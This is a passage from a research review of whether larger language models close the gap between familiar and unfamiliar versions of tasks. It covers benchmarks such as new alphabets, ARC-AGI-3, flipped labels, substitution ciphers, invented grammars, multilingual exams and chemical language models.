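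Interference from the usual alphabetical order may be a more persistent problem. *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (2025), a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, includes one in which models sort words by a new alphabet. Some alphabets swap two letters or move one or two to the beginning or end, while others are completely new. Some models described the new order correctly but still sorted by the English one, an error that weak counting would not explain.

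McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) found that o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, still did better on common material than on rare material. Its largest improvements over earlier models were on rare variants of common tasks, such as forming an acronym from the second letter of each word instead of the first. But when o1 decoded a shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places along the alphabet, it was more accurate if the hidden message was probable English text. It also tended to use more reasoning tokens on less probable material, so a model may use more computation on the unfamiliar version of a task even where its accuracy is the same.

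### Longer rows and wider ranges of numbers

*I-RAVEN-X* (Camposampiero, Hersche and colleagues, 2025) compared reasoning models with ordinary language models on numerical versions of Raven's matrices. The original puzzles have three panels per row and about 10 possible values for each panel attribute. The harder version has 10 panels per row and up to 1,000 values per attribute. The table shows accuracy on attributes that follow an arithmetic rule, along with gap measures calculated from the published scores.

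| Model | Original | Harder version | Transfer gap | Retention | Log-odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 70B | 0.450 | 0.004 | 0.45 | 0.01 | 5.32 |
| GPT-4 | 0.736 | 0.084 | 0.65 | 0.11 | 3.41 |
| DeepSeek R1, distilled into Llama 70B | 0.694 | 0.544 | 0.15 | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.748 | 0.658 | 0.09 | 0.88 | 0.43 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 0.744 | 0.608 | 0.14 | 0.82 | 0.63 |
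| o3-mini, high effort | 0.861 | 0.601 | 0.26 | 0.70 | 1.41 |

The first two are ordinary language models and the rest are reasoning models. The ordinary models almost completely failed at arithmetic in the harder version, even though they received 21 prompts per problem while the reasoning models received only one.

The two 70-billion-parameter models are the most useful comparison because size can't explain the difference between them. DeepSeek made the distilled model by further training a Llama model of that size on text generated by R1. In the harder version, the distilled model averaged 6,324 tokens per problem and solved 54.4% of the arithmetic, while Llama-3 averaged 21 tokens and solved 0.4%. This comparison can't separate the effect of the extra training from that of the extra computation, and the Llama releases may not be identical. The full DeepSeek R1, which has 671 billion parameters,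 kept somewhat more of its accuracy than the distilled model, but that difference is small compared with the one between the two 70-billion-parameter models.

More computation did not always narrow the gap. On the harder puzzles, o3-mini wrote 19,449 tokens at high effort, up from 7,209 at medium effort. Its accuracy rose by 12 points on the original puzzles but did not improve on the harder ones, so the gap grew on all three measures.

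The harder version has both longer rows and a wider range of values. With the length fixed at 10 panels, raising the range from 100 to 1,000 reduced GPT-4's arithmetic accuracy from 25.1% to 8.4%, but DeepSeek R1's only from 67.7% to 65.8%. The puzzles still use familiar numbers in their usual order, so they test whether a model can carry out a rule on longer rows and larger numbers. This is a smaller departure from its training than an arbitrary order of symbols.

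The reasoning models were much less robust when Camposampiero and colleagues added 10 irrelevant attributes and replaced exact values with probabilities spread over several values. Accuracy on whole puzzles fell from 81.0% to 17.0% for o3-mini and from 82.8% to 23.2% for R1. Guessing would give 12.5%.

### Correct answers from unintended rules

A model can become more accurate on new puzzles without finding the rule they were meant to test. Beger, Yi, Mitchell and colleagues (2025) examined this in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, using ConceptARC, a set of 480 puzzles on simple concepts such as inside and outside. Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after a change, and the solver has to make the same change to a new grid. The researchers asked three reasoning models from 2025 (OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and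 Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4) to give both the answer and their rule.

The models received the grids as text, with a number from 0 to 9 for each colour. At medium effort, o3 solved 77.1% of the puzzles, compared with 73% for people, who saw the grids as images. With code also available, o3 solved 75.6%, but about 27% of its correct answers came with a rule that was wrong or missed the intended idea. The share was about the same for Gemini, 19% for Claude and 7% for people. The human figure is less certain because the researchers could not classify about 19% of the rules people gave with their correct answers.

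Some of the unintended rules depended on the numbers that stood for colours. In one puzzle, the intended rule was to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini instead sorted the objects by size and then by colour number, and removed the first two. This rule fitted all the examples but gave the wrong answer for the new grid. Gemini treated the usual order of the colour numbers as meaningful, although they were arbitrary labels. Models make a similar mistake when they follow the ordinary alphabet even though the prompt gives a different one.

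A rule like this would fail if the labels changed, so a test with new labels could reveal it. Beger and colleagues report that preliminary experiments of this kind on two related benchmarks, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, suggest that models have overfitted to the standard number code. Researchers using letter-string problems could likewise ask models to state the rule in words. This could help show whether a larger model narrows the gap because it finds more shortcuts that happen to work in both alphabets.

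Scores can also understate what a model has understood. When o3 saw the grids as images and could run code, it stated the intended rule for 40.0% of the puzzles but produced a correct grid for only 29.2%. Without code, it produced correct grids for 5.6%. The models often used code to analyse the images, so code helped with a side task, as it had for GPT-4 in the shuffled alphabet. When the grids were given as easily read text, code did not raise any model's accuracy, but more reasoning effort did, with o3 rising from 68.3% at low effort to 77.1% at medium. Webb and colleagues' result for GPT-4 therefore doesn't mean that later models need code for every unfamiliar puzzle.

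### ARC-AGI-3

Newer models have made rapid progress on a more demanding test of unfamiliar rules. ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, consists of small turn-based games with no instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal by acting. In May, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Claude Opus 4.7. By July, GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 7.8%, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6*. The September figures below come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and the December figures come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

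| Model | Reported | Standard setup | Setup that keeps the model's reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | December 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December 2026 | 81.2% | – |
| Gemini 4 Argon | December 2026 | 49.8% | 97.5% |

In the standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The other setup preserves the model's reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already reported that the same two changes had a large effect on GPT-5.6.

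These differences arise within a single model, so they aren't due to its size or training. Reasoning effort also mattered in the standard setup, where GPT-6 Astra scored 38.6% at medium effort and 62.7% at maximum effort. Maximum effort also cost less in total ($26,098 against $48,090) because the model finished the games in fewer moves. When the setup kept the model's reasoning, the effort setting made almost no difference from medium upwards, and the model scored at least 98.4% at every level.

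The May failures were similar to some of those in shuffled alphabets. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reports that GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 mistook new games for familiar ones such as Tetris and Breakout, and played by the wrong rules. By September, ARC Prize was describing a different pattern in GPT-6 Astra, which wrote the rules of a new game as logical statements and invented a shorthand to keep track of the game. GPT-4 did something similar when it turned letters into positions, but GPT-6 Astra had to discover the rules first.

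Models this good at learning new games probably fail simple symbol puzzles less often than the models of 2024 did. ARC-AGI-3 can't show whether size is why they learn the games well, because the developers have changed much else between releases and have not published the models' sizes. It also has no familiar version to compare with the new games, so it can't be used to measure a transfer gap.

Progress has been less complete on some other kinds of analogy. In *ARCANA*, Chen, Wang and Wang (October 2026) tested whether models could apply an idea from real objects or physical events to changes in an abstract grid. They reported that a range of language models still did distinctly worse than people.

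Small models can also do fairly well on unfamiliar puzzles if their developers design them for the purpose. Faisal reports that a model with 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard of ARC-AGI-2, a set of grid puzzles. The winning entry in the 2025 competition had scored 24.03%, but on the private leaderboard, so the two scores are not directly comparable. Llama-3.1 405B, which solved 27% of Stevenson and colleagues' symbol problems, has more than 5,000 times as many parameters as the small model.

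## Other unfamiliar codes, labels and languages across model sizes

Besides using new alphabets, researchers have swapped the labels in classification tasks, replaced words according to a hidden code and generated whole languages at random, often testing models of more than one size. These tests can show whether the alphabet results are part of a wider pattern. Larger Llama and Gemma models solved more symbol problems but still lost much of the accuracy they had with the familiar alphabet. Some of the other tests have no familiar version, so they can show whether larger models do better on unfamiliar material but not whether the transfer gap shrinks.

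### Flipped labels

A language model can learn to classify text from a few labelled examples in its prompt, without any change to its parameters. This is called in-context learning. If the examples are film reviews marked "positive" or "negative", the model can rely on the usual meaning of the labels or work out from the examples which label goes with which kind of review. Both methods normally give the same answer. In *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently*, Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues (2023) made them give different answers by flipping the labels, so that the prompt marked every favourable review "negative" and every unfavourable one "positive".

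The study tested five families of OpenAI and Google models from 2020 to 2022 on six two-label tasks, using 16 examples per label. It scored answers against the original labels, so a model that ignored the flip would score as usual, while one that followed it perfectly would score close to zero.

Small models' scores hardly changed. The largest GPT-3 model, with about 175 billion parameters, fell only to chance (50%). But text-davinci-002, a later OpenAI model of undisclosed size, fell from 90.3% to 22.5%, so it gave the flipped label about 77.5% of the time. Its transfer gap was about 13 points and its retention 0.86. A model that scored 80% normally and ignored the flip would have a gap of 60 points. Larger models had higher accuracy on flipped labels and a smaller gap.

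Google's PaLM models are the best evidence that size itself matters, because the versions with 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters were trained on the same data with the same procedure. When all the labels were flipped, the lowest PaLM score was 31%, so 69% of the answers matched the flipped labels. Jerry Wei and colleagues call the ability to follow flipped labels emergent, though three sizes are too few to tell a sudden jump from a steady rise.

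Post-training could cancel the benefit of size. Flan-PaLM is PaLM after instruction tuning, which is further training on tasks phrased as instructions. No Flan-PaLM model, including the one with 540 billion parameters, fell below chance when the labels were flipped.

In a second experiment, the researchers replaced the labels with unrelated words such as "foo" and "bar". These labels are like a symbol alphabet because they have no usual meaning to override, whereas flipped labels are more like a shuffled alphabet. Small models lost more accuracy than large ones, so the gap again narrowed with size. On a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, PaLM was near chance at 8 and 62 billion parameters but well above it at 540 billion.

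Instruction tuning helped with unrelated labels, where Flan-PaLM 8B scored 9.6 points higher than PaLM 8B, but it made models worse at following flipped labels. A change in post-training could likewise improve results on symbols while worsening those on shuffled letters, or the reverse.

Flipped labels are much easier to apply than a new alphabet. The model only has to reverse an answer it can already produce, and the prompt includes 32 examples with flipped labels. A shuffled alphabet changes the neighbours of up to 26 letters, and the prompt usually states the new order only once.

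### An override rate that could only be zero

Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, tested whether small models could learn flipped labels from one to eight examples in the prompt, using eight openly downloadable models of 1 to 12 billion parameters and eight classification tasks. Krishna Kumar reported an override rate of exactly zero for every model and task, and concluded that a few examples cannot override the meaning of a label at these sizes.

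The rate could not have been anything else. It counts an answer only if the answer matches both the true label and the flipped label:

f(x) = y and f(x) = φ(y)

Here f(x) is the model's answer, y is the true label and φ(y) is the label that replaces it. For a favourable review, y is POS and φ(y) is NEG, and no answer can be both. The tasks with three or four labels replace each label with the next one in a cycle, so y and φ(y) always differ there too. A model that followed the flipped labels perfectly would also have an override rate of zero.

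The paper also describes the measure in words, as the share of answers that are correct under the flipped labels. That share would have been a fair test, and it can be calculated from the detailed results. The reported accuracy leaves out unrecognisable answers, so in a two-label task the share is 100% minus that accuracy. With eight flipped examples, Llama-3.1 8B without instruction tuning gave the flipped label for 62.6% of the sentences in one set of film reviews, 58.9% of the reviews in another, and 65.4% of the texts in a hate-speech task. A model of this size can therefore follow flipped labels more often than not.

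More examples would probably have raised these figures. In the first set of film reviews, the same model followed the flipped labels in 16.6% of cases with two examples, 33.6% with four and 62.6% with eight. Jerry Wei and colleagues gave their models 32 examples. The models here were also told to classify each review as POS or NEG, but not that the labels had changed, so a model that kept the usual meanings was arguably following its instructions.

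Three of the models belong to one family, Google's Gemma-3 (2025). This table averages their results with eight examples over the five two-label tasks:

| | 1 billion | 4 billion | 12 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with normal labels | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| Share of answers that followed flipped labels | 0.47 | 0.29 | 0.40 |
| Transfer gap | 0.28 | 0.52 | 0.44 |
| Retention | 0.63 | 0.36 | 0.48 |
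| Log-odds gap | 1.20 | 2.33 | 2.09 |

Accuracy with normal labels rose with size, but the smallest model followed the flipped labels most often and had the smallest gap on every measure. It followed them 47% of the time, which is close to chance, so this is weak evidence that it transferred best. The two larger models were further below chance, so they kept the usual meanings more often. This may be because the expectation of the usual meanings grows stronger with size before the ability to override it appears.

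All three Gemma models were instruction-tuned, which may have made them follow the flip less often. Llama-3.1 8B followed it more often without instruction tuning than with it in four of the five tasks, which agrees with the earlier result for PaLM.

### Substitution ciphers

When a model classifies a partly scrambled text correctly, it may have learned the code from the prompt, or it may have relied on the words that were left alone. Fang, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *ICL CIPHERS*, separated these by comparing two kinds of substitution:

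- In a *reversible* cipher, each chosen token always becomes the same other token. If "school" becomes "apple" once, it does so every time.
- In an *irreversible* cipher, each occurrence of a chosen token becomes a fresh random one, so there is no code to learn.

Both ciphers replace the same tokens and leave the same words readable. If a model does better with the reversible cipher, the consistency of the substitutions must have helped. The researchers swapped only tokens of similar frequency and, where possible, picked examples that contained the test item's replaced tokens.

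In two of the four tasks, the models judged whether a review was favourable (SST-2 and Amazon). In the other two, they chose the best of four endings to a passage (HellaSwag) or which of two options a missing word refers to (WinoGrande). With 20 examples in the prompt, four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters did better with the reversible cipher in 13 of 16 comparisons, by up to 9.5 points.

Fang and colleagues compared the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama-3.1, both released in 2024 and neither instruction-tuned. The figures below are percentages, averaged over prompts with 5 to 50 examples.

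| Task (share of vocabulary replaced) | 8B, irreversible | 8B, reversible | Difference | 70B, irreversible | 70B, reversible | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (50%) | 59.1 | 62.5 | 3.4 | 69.6 | 73.5 | 3.9 |
| Amazon (60%) | 65.8 | 72.9 | 7.1 | 77.7 | 81.9 | 4.1 |
| HellaSwag (30%) | 31.0 | 32.9 | 1.9 | 40.1 | 42.6 | 2.5 |
| WinoGrande (10%) | 53.9 | 55.0 | 1.1 | 68.8 | 70.7 | 1.9 |

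The difference between the ciphers did not grow with model size. Averaged over the four tasks, it was 3.4 points (0.15 in log-odds) for the smaller model and 3.1 points (0.16 in log-odds) for the larger.

The larger model was still much more accurate on text with a reversible cipher, by about 11 points on average. But its advantage was just as large with the irreversible cipher, where there was no code to learn. The advantage therefore came from better use of the readable words or better knowledge of the tasks, rather than from learning more of the code. Testing only the reversible cipher could easily have made this look like better learning of the code.

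A larger difference here means more learning, so the difference is not a transfer gap. The size comparison also has no scores for plain text, so it can't show how much the cipher reduced each model's accuracy.

The difference between the models also varied by task. With 50 examples on the Amazon reviews, the small model scored 10.1 points higher with the reversible cipher than with the irreversible one, while the large model scored only 3.7 points higher. The large model already scored 82.0% with the irreversible cipher, so it may have had less room to improve. On the other three tasks, the large model benefited slightly more than the small one.

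A model can also benefit from a reversible cipher without recovering the original words. If "love" always becomes "today", the model may learn that "today" appears in favourable reviews. Fang and colleagues looked for more direct evidence in the intermediate layers of the 8-billion-parameter model. As the model processed more substitutions, these layers came to favour the substitute over the original word where the substitute appeared. The irreversible cipher produced no such trend. The model had evidently learned something about where each substitute belongs, but this falls short of translating the text back into English.

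### Languages drawn at random

*Randomly Sampled Language Reasoning Problems Elucidate Limitations of In-Context Learning* (Gupta, Sanders and Solar-Lezama, 2025) uses very simple languages drawn at random, whereas flipped labels and ciphers alter tasks that models already know.

A machine with three internal states defines each language, which uses the letters *a*, *b* and *c*. Each letter in a string moves the machine to a state that depends only on the current state and the letter. The string belongs to the language if the machine finishes in an accepting state. For example, if *a*, *b* and *c* stand for 0, 1 and 2, one such machine accepts exactly the strings whose digits add up to a multiple of 3.

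The models had two tasks, *completion* and *labelling*. In completion, they saw 30 strings from the language and had to finish a new one so that it also belonged. In labelling, they saw a single string with a digit after each letter and had to supply the last digit. The digit was 1 if the string up to that point belonged to the language and 0 if it did not. In the language of strings with an even number of *a*'s, for example, *a b c a* becomes a0b0c0a1. The main prompts contained no explanation of how the strings were made.

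The baseline was an *n-gram* rule, which finds earlier places where the last few symbols appeared and copies what came next. The table gives accuracy in per cent for the four pairs of 2024 models that differ mainly in size. Each model was given 1,000 languages.

| Model | Completion, smaller | Completion, larger | Labelling, smaller | Labelling, larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 8B and 70B | 73.8 | 71.4 | 87.5 | 87.7 |
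| Llama 3.1, 8B and 70B | 75.2 | 71.8 | 88.0 | 87.7 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7B and 32B | 73.5 | 76.8 | 88.7 | 88.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 Coder Instruct, 7B and 32B | 79.5 | 79.2 | 88.3 | 87.9 |
| 4-gram rule | 89.6 | – | 91.1 | – |

Greater size did not reliably help. At completion, the larger Llama models were less accurate than the smaller ones, but the larger general Qwen model was more accurate than its smaller counterpart. Labelling scores barely differed between sizes. When the prompt did not explain the problem, all the language models in the study did worse than the 4-gram rule on both tasks.

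How a model splits text into tokens may have affected the completion scores. Adding commas so that every model received one letter at a time lowered accuracy. Differences in tokenization are less of a concern when comparing models within a family, which usually share a tokenizer, than when comparing Llama with Qwen.

The test has no familiar version, so it can't measure a transfer gap. Some of the languages may also not be new to the models, because there are only 78,786 of these machines and some follow well-known rules. But a rule can be common in training data and still be hard to recognise in an unfamiliar form. The models examined on the divisible-by-3 language did worse on it than on the average language. When Claude 3.5 had to explain its answers for this language, none of its 1,000 explanations mentioned a sum or a remainder.

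Reasoning models scored much higher when the prompt explained the problem. In the labelling task, GPT-5 (August 2025) scored 83.6% with the plain prompt and 96.7% when the prompt said that a three-state machine had produced the digits. A search through all possible machines scores only 96.4%, because the string doesn't always determine the answer. OpenAI's o3-mini rose from 74.7% to 92.4% when the prompt described the machine as a house with coloured rooms. GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, did not improve with either description.

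GPT-5 could therefore apply this kind of rule but often failed to discover it from the string alone. With completion, its best score was 87.5%, still below that of the 4-gram rule. It was tested on only 30 languages in each task. Because its size is undisclosed, its improvement is evidence about prompts and reasoning, not scale.

### Judging strings by a stated grammar

A prompt can also state the rules in full, as the alphabet tests do. Petty, Hu and colleagues, in *RELIC*, gave models an invented grammar and asked whether it could produce a particular string. Their paper appeared in *Transactions of the Association for Computational Linguistics* in July 2026, but the OpenAI results date from April and May 2025. A very small invented grammar of this kind has five rules:

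- S → P Q
- P → K L
- K → t8
- L → t3
- Q → t5

The answer for `t8 t3 t5` is yes, because S can be replaced with P Q, P with K L, and then K, L and Q with `t8`, `t3` and `t5`. The answer for `t3 t8 t5` is no, because K comes before L and no other rule allows the reverse order. In the real test, a grammar could have up to 500 rules of each type (such as P → K L, or K → t8), a symbol could have several possible replacements, and strings had up to 50 symbols.

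This table gives accuracy averaged equally over strings that belong to the language and strings that do not, so guessing scores 50%.

| Model | Type | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | Ordinary | 48.8 |
| Gemma 3 4B | Ordinary | 48.7 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | Ordinary | 54.1 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | Ordinary | 63.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | Ordinary | 53.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled into Qwen 7B | Reasoning | 47.9 |
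| o4-mini | Reasoning | 59.2 |
| o3 | Reasoning | 70.4 |

The two Gemma models, the only pair with known sizes, scored at chance, so the test can't show whether size helped. Fine-tuning them on RELIC problems with the correct answers made no significant difference.

OpenAI has not disclosed the sizes of the GPT-4.1 models, though their names suggest an order. GPT-4.1 mini, the middle one, did best, about 9 points ahead of the full model. This is partly because the full model rejected most strings, including many that belonged to the language. Mini accepted almost every string of 50 symbols. The overall scores therefore reflect each model's bias towards accepting or rejecting strings as well as its ability to apply the grammar.

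Accuracy fell as grammars and strings grew. Most of the eight models did well with small grammars and short strings, but all were near chance with the largest grammars. Strings became much harder between 5 and 15 symbols, depending on the model.

With standard methods, the number of steps in the full procedure grows in proportion to the number of rules and to the cube of the string's length, so a string of 50 symbols takes about 125 times as many steps as one of 10. The models did not increase their computation to match. The number of tokens they wrote while answering peaked on fairly short strings, at roughly a tenth of the permitted maximum, then fell as the strings got longer.

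Petty and colleagues used GPT-5 to classify the written reasoning of the GPT-4.1 models. The models often tried to derive short strings from the rules, but for longer strings they switched to guessing from features such as length. OpenAI does not show the full reasoning of o3 and o4-mini, but their token counts followed the same pattern, which suggests that they also switched to guessing.

RELIC doesn't measure a transfer gap, because every grammar in it is new and its problems differ only in how much work they take. In the alphabet tests, the extra work could likewise cause the drop in accuracy from one added generalisation to three, even in the ordinary alphabet. A larger model might also handle longer strings before it starts to guess, without being better at applying unfamiliar rules.

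### English and the original language

*INCLUDE-2.0*, by Romanou and colleagues, is a much larger test with real languages. It has more than 220,000 multiple-choice questions in 91 languages, mostly from local school, university and professional exams. Each question also has an English translation, so the researchers could give a model the same question in both languages.

English is the familiar version here, and the gap is accuracy in English minus accuracy in the original language. The table gives accuracy in percent and the gap in percentage points, averaged over all the languages, for five families of open models from 2024 and 2025.

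| Family | Smallest and largest size | Original language | English | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 8B, 70B | 34.7, 54.5 | 47.0, 59.2 | 12.3, 4.7 |
| Gemma 3 | 4B, 27B | 45.1, 59.9 | 50.8, 60.7 | 5.7, 0.8 |
| Qwen 3 | 8B, 32B | 54.5, 58.6 | 59.3, 62.0 | 4.8, 3.4 |
| Aya Expanse | 8B, 32B | 39.4, 48.0 | 49.3, 55.1 | 9.9, 7.1 |
| Apertus | 8B, 70B | 38.0, 38.5 | 42.6, 43.9 | 4.6, 5.4 |

In every model family, larger models were more accurate in both languages. The gap between the languages narrowed with size in four families and widened slightly in Apertus, but Romanou and colleagues found no reliable narrowing overall.

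They used the interaction regression described earlier, with U equal to 1 for a question in its original language and 0 for its English translation. A positive b3 would mean that the gap between the two versions narrows with model size. Because the effect of size can differ between model families, five families are a small sample for estimating it, even with a very large number of questions.

In a rough calculation from the table that counts each family as one observation, the log-odds gap narrows by 0.17 on average for every tenfold increase in size (95% interval −0.01 to 0.34). This suggests narrowing but doesn't rule out a constant gap. The calculation is much cruder than the regression, which can use the individual answers.

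Even a clear result would be weak evidence about whether models can transfer a rule, because many of the questions depend on facts. A model may fail in both languages if it never learned the fact, or succeed in only one if the fact is easier to retrieve there. On questions about knowledge found mainly in local sources, such as folk practices and regional cooking, both models did worse in English. GPT-5.5 scored 72.5% in the original language and 63.4% in English, and Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 75.2% and 63.3%. The translations may have lost some information, but the local language may also make it easier for a model to retrieve what it learned from local texts.

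Questions whose answers do not depend on region, such as those in mathematics and physics, are closer to a test of rule transfer. On these, the gap shrank from 16.3 to 10.1 points in Llama, 9.2 to 4.0 in Gemma, 9.6 to 7.3 in Qwen and 16.5 to 13.0 in Aya. In Apertus it was 9.2 points at both sizes.

Most of these languages probably appear in the training data, though less often than English. A larger model may have learned more of them, so this narrowing does not show that larger models perform better with new conventions. The languages are more like Greek letters, with which Llama-3.1 405B kept most of its accuracy, than like symbols.

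### When larger models do worse

Larger models are sometimes less accurate, as were the larger Llama models that completed random strings. The Inverse Scaling Prize, a public contest whose organisers published the results in 2023, sought tasks that show this pattern. One winning entry gave familiar symbols new meanings. For example, the prompt might define π as 462 and ask for its first digit. The right answer is 4, but larger models were more likely to answer 3, the first digit of its usual value.

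This is the opposite of the result for flipped labels, which larger models were more likely to follow. The amount of evidence in the prompt may explain part of the contrast, since Jerry Wei and colleagues gave 32 examples of the flipped labels, while a redefinition may appear only once. A new alphabet is closer to a redefinition in this respect. Some of the contest's downward trends also reversed in still larger models, so a decline over one range of sizes does not reliably predict a decline over the next.

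A larger model can also lose accuracy because of how it answers. A 2026 study of 31 models found that, on problems where larger models did worse than smaller ones, asking for brief answers removed much of the larger models' disadvantage, so they evidently could solve many of the problems they had failed. Stevenson and colleagues limited answers to 10 tokens in their alphabet tests, so long answers can't explain why the largest models they tested failed with symbols. But when tests let models write freely, comparisons of model size should also include a version that asks for brief answers.

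## Models of different sizes trained on known data

Researchers who train or fine-tune models themselves can check whether a test item was in the data, which they can only infer with commercial models. They can also train models of several sizes on the same data, which removes many of the other differences between models. But these models are usually small or cover a narrow domain such as chemistry, so the results may not carry over to large language models.

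None of the studies below used letter strings in new alphabets. They are useful here mainly because several provide evidence about a more specific hypothesis, that greater size improves transfer only when the training data are varied enough.

### Predicting choices in psychology experiments

Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, fine-tuned fourteen language models of 135 million to 14 billion parameters to predict people's choices in psychology experiments. The training data were 10.7 million choices by more than 60,000 people in 160 experiments. The researchers then tested the models on new participants in those experiments and on 18 other experiments. Their main comparison covers five Qwen3 and three Llama-3 models, which could all read equally long transcripts.

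They measured loss in nats. If a model gives probability p to the choice a person made, its loss on that choice is −ln(p). The loss is 0 when p is 1, and 0.69 when p is one half. An average loss of 0.53 means that the model typically gave the person's choice a probability of about 0.59. Reducing the loss by 0.10 nats raises this typical probability by about a tenth of its value, and reducing it by 0.01 nats by about a hundredth.

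The table shows how much lower the loss was for a model ten times larger. The last column shows how much the gap in loss narrowed, which is the difference between the two reductions.

| Model family | Gain on the 160 experiments | Gain on the 18 others | Narrowing of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, before fine-tuning | 0.062 | 0.118 | 0.056 |
| Qwen3, after fine-tuning | 0.014 | 0.104 | 0.090 |
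| Llama-3, before fine-tuning | 0.177 | 0.204 | 0.027 |
| Llama-3, after fine-tuning | 0.026 | 0.172 | 0.146 |

After fine-tuning, model size made little difference on familiar experiments but still helped considerably on new ones. The usual complaint about large models is the opposite, that they improve on familiar material but transfer no better.

The reason is mostly that larger models had little room to improve on the familiar experiments. People's choices are partly random, which limits how well any model can predict them, and the small models may already have been close to that limit. All eight models had losses between 0.509 and 0.537 on the familiar experiments, compared with 0.788 to 1.033 on the new ones. On the new experiments, the gain from a tenfold increase in size was slightly smaller after fine-tuning than before.

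Some of the narrowing is also unrelated to familiarity. Larger models already improved more on the 18 experiments than on the 160 before fine-tuning, when neither set was special to the models. For Qwen3, this accounts for 0.056 of the 0.090 nats of narrowing. Because the two sets contain different experiments, the difference in loss between them is not strictly a transfer gap.

The gains from fine-tuning transferred poorly to new experiments. All fourteen fine-tuned models did better on the familiar experiments than Qwen3-14B without fine-tuning, the best of the original models, but only three did better than it on the new ones. On familiar experiments, a small model could also make up for its size if fine-tuning could change more of it. The 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3, fine-tuned with the setting that allowed the most change, matched the 14-billion-parameter one fine-tuned with the setting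 that allowed the least, but Oh and Gobet did not repeat this comparison on the new experiments.

The 18 experiments were new relative to the fine-tuning data, but the developers of Qwen3 and Llama-3 have not published the text used in earlier training, which may have included descriptions of similar experiments.

The study can't show whether the benefit of size depends on varied data. Oh and Gobet trained on smaller portions of the data, but every portion included all 160 experiments, so they varied only the number of participants. For the largest Qwen3 model, each doubling of the data brought a smaller gain than the last, from 0.016 nats down to 0.008. Oh and Gobet suggest that a wider range of experiments would probably help more.

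### Molecules unlike the training data

In *A Large Scale Investigation of Scaling Limits in Chemical Language Models*, Balaji, Chitsaz and colleagues (2026) varied both model size and the set of training molecules. A chemical language model learns to predict the next symbol in a molecule written as text, such as CCO for ethanol in SMILES notation. The researchers trained models of 0.5 million to 1 billion parameters from scratch, so they knew all the data the models were trained on.

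They held back four sets of molecules from training:

- a random sample, which is the in-distribution test
- molecules whose *scaffold*, or core structure of rings and links, does not occur in the training data
- the heaviest molecules
- the molecules least similar to the rest of the collection

The next table gives the loss in bits per molecule for models trained on PubChem, a public database. A bit is about 0.69 nats, and lowering the loss by one bit doubles the probability that the model assigns to the molecule's text.

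| Test molecules | 0.5 million parameters | 5 million | 32 million | 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 71.5 | 54.1 | 48.1 | 45.0 |
| New scaffolds | 72.9 | 55.2 | 49.1 | 45.9 |
| Heaviest | 422 | 243 | 168 | 126 |
| Least similar | 172 | 92 | 68 | 59 |
| Least similar minus random | 100.5 | 37.9 | 19.9 | 14.0 |

Loss fell with size on all four sets. Molecules with new scaffolds were hardly harder than the random sample at any size, so a molecule can be absent from the training data without being much harder for the model. The gap between the least similar molecules and the random sample shrank from 100.5 to 14.0 bits, and the ratio of the two losses fell from 2.4 to 1.3. Most of this happened among very small models, with the gap falling by about 81 bits between 0.5 and 32 million parameters but only by another 6 between 32 million and 1 billion.

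The heaviest molecules take more symbols to write, so their loss per molecule would be higher even if the model predicted each symbol equally well. Larger models were also trained on more data, at 20 tokens per parameter, so the table shows the combined effect of model size and training data.

Balaji and colleagues repeated the test with three other collections, each with its own held-back molecules, and the result depended on the collection. The last column below gives a rough estimate of how many times the largest model went through each collection, based on the amount of training and the typical length of a molecule's text.

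| Collection | Molecules | Range | Relative gap as models grew | Passes by the 1-billion model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MOSES | 1.9 million | Narrow, drug-like | Widened | About 380 |
| ChEMBL | 1.9 million | Molecules with known biological activity | Widened | About 220 |
| PubChem | 100 million | Broad | Narrowed | About 4 |
| ZINC-22 | 1.5 billion | Broadest | Narrowed | About 0.3 |

This fits the hypothesis that model size helps transfer only when the training data is varied. But the two broad collections are also at least fifty times larger than the other two, so the cause could be variety, quantity or repetition. A large model that sees the same molecules hundreds of times may memorise them, which could widen the gap even if the collection were varied. Training the same models on 1.9 million molecules drawn at random from ZINC-22 would help to separate the effect of variety from those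 of quantity and repetition.

Lower loss did not lead to better new molecules. The researchers sampled 30,000 molecules from each model and measured how far they were, as a group, from the held-back random sample. A lower distance is better. With PubChem, it was 2.8 at 5 million parameters, 5.1 at 32 million and 4.8 at 1 billion. For the 32-million model, the distance to the least similar molecules was 29. A model can learn to give unusual molecules a higher probability and still almost never produce one, because its samples follow the training data.

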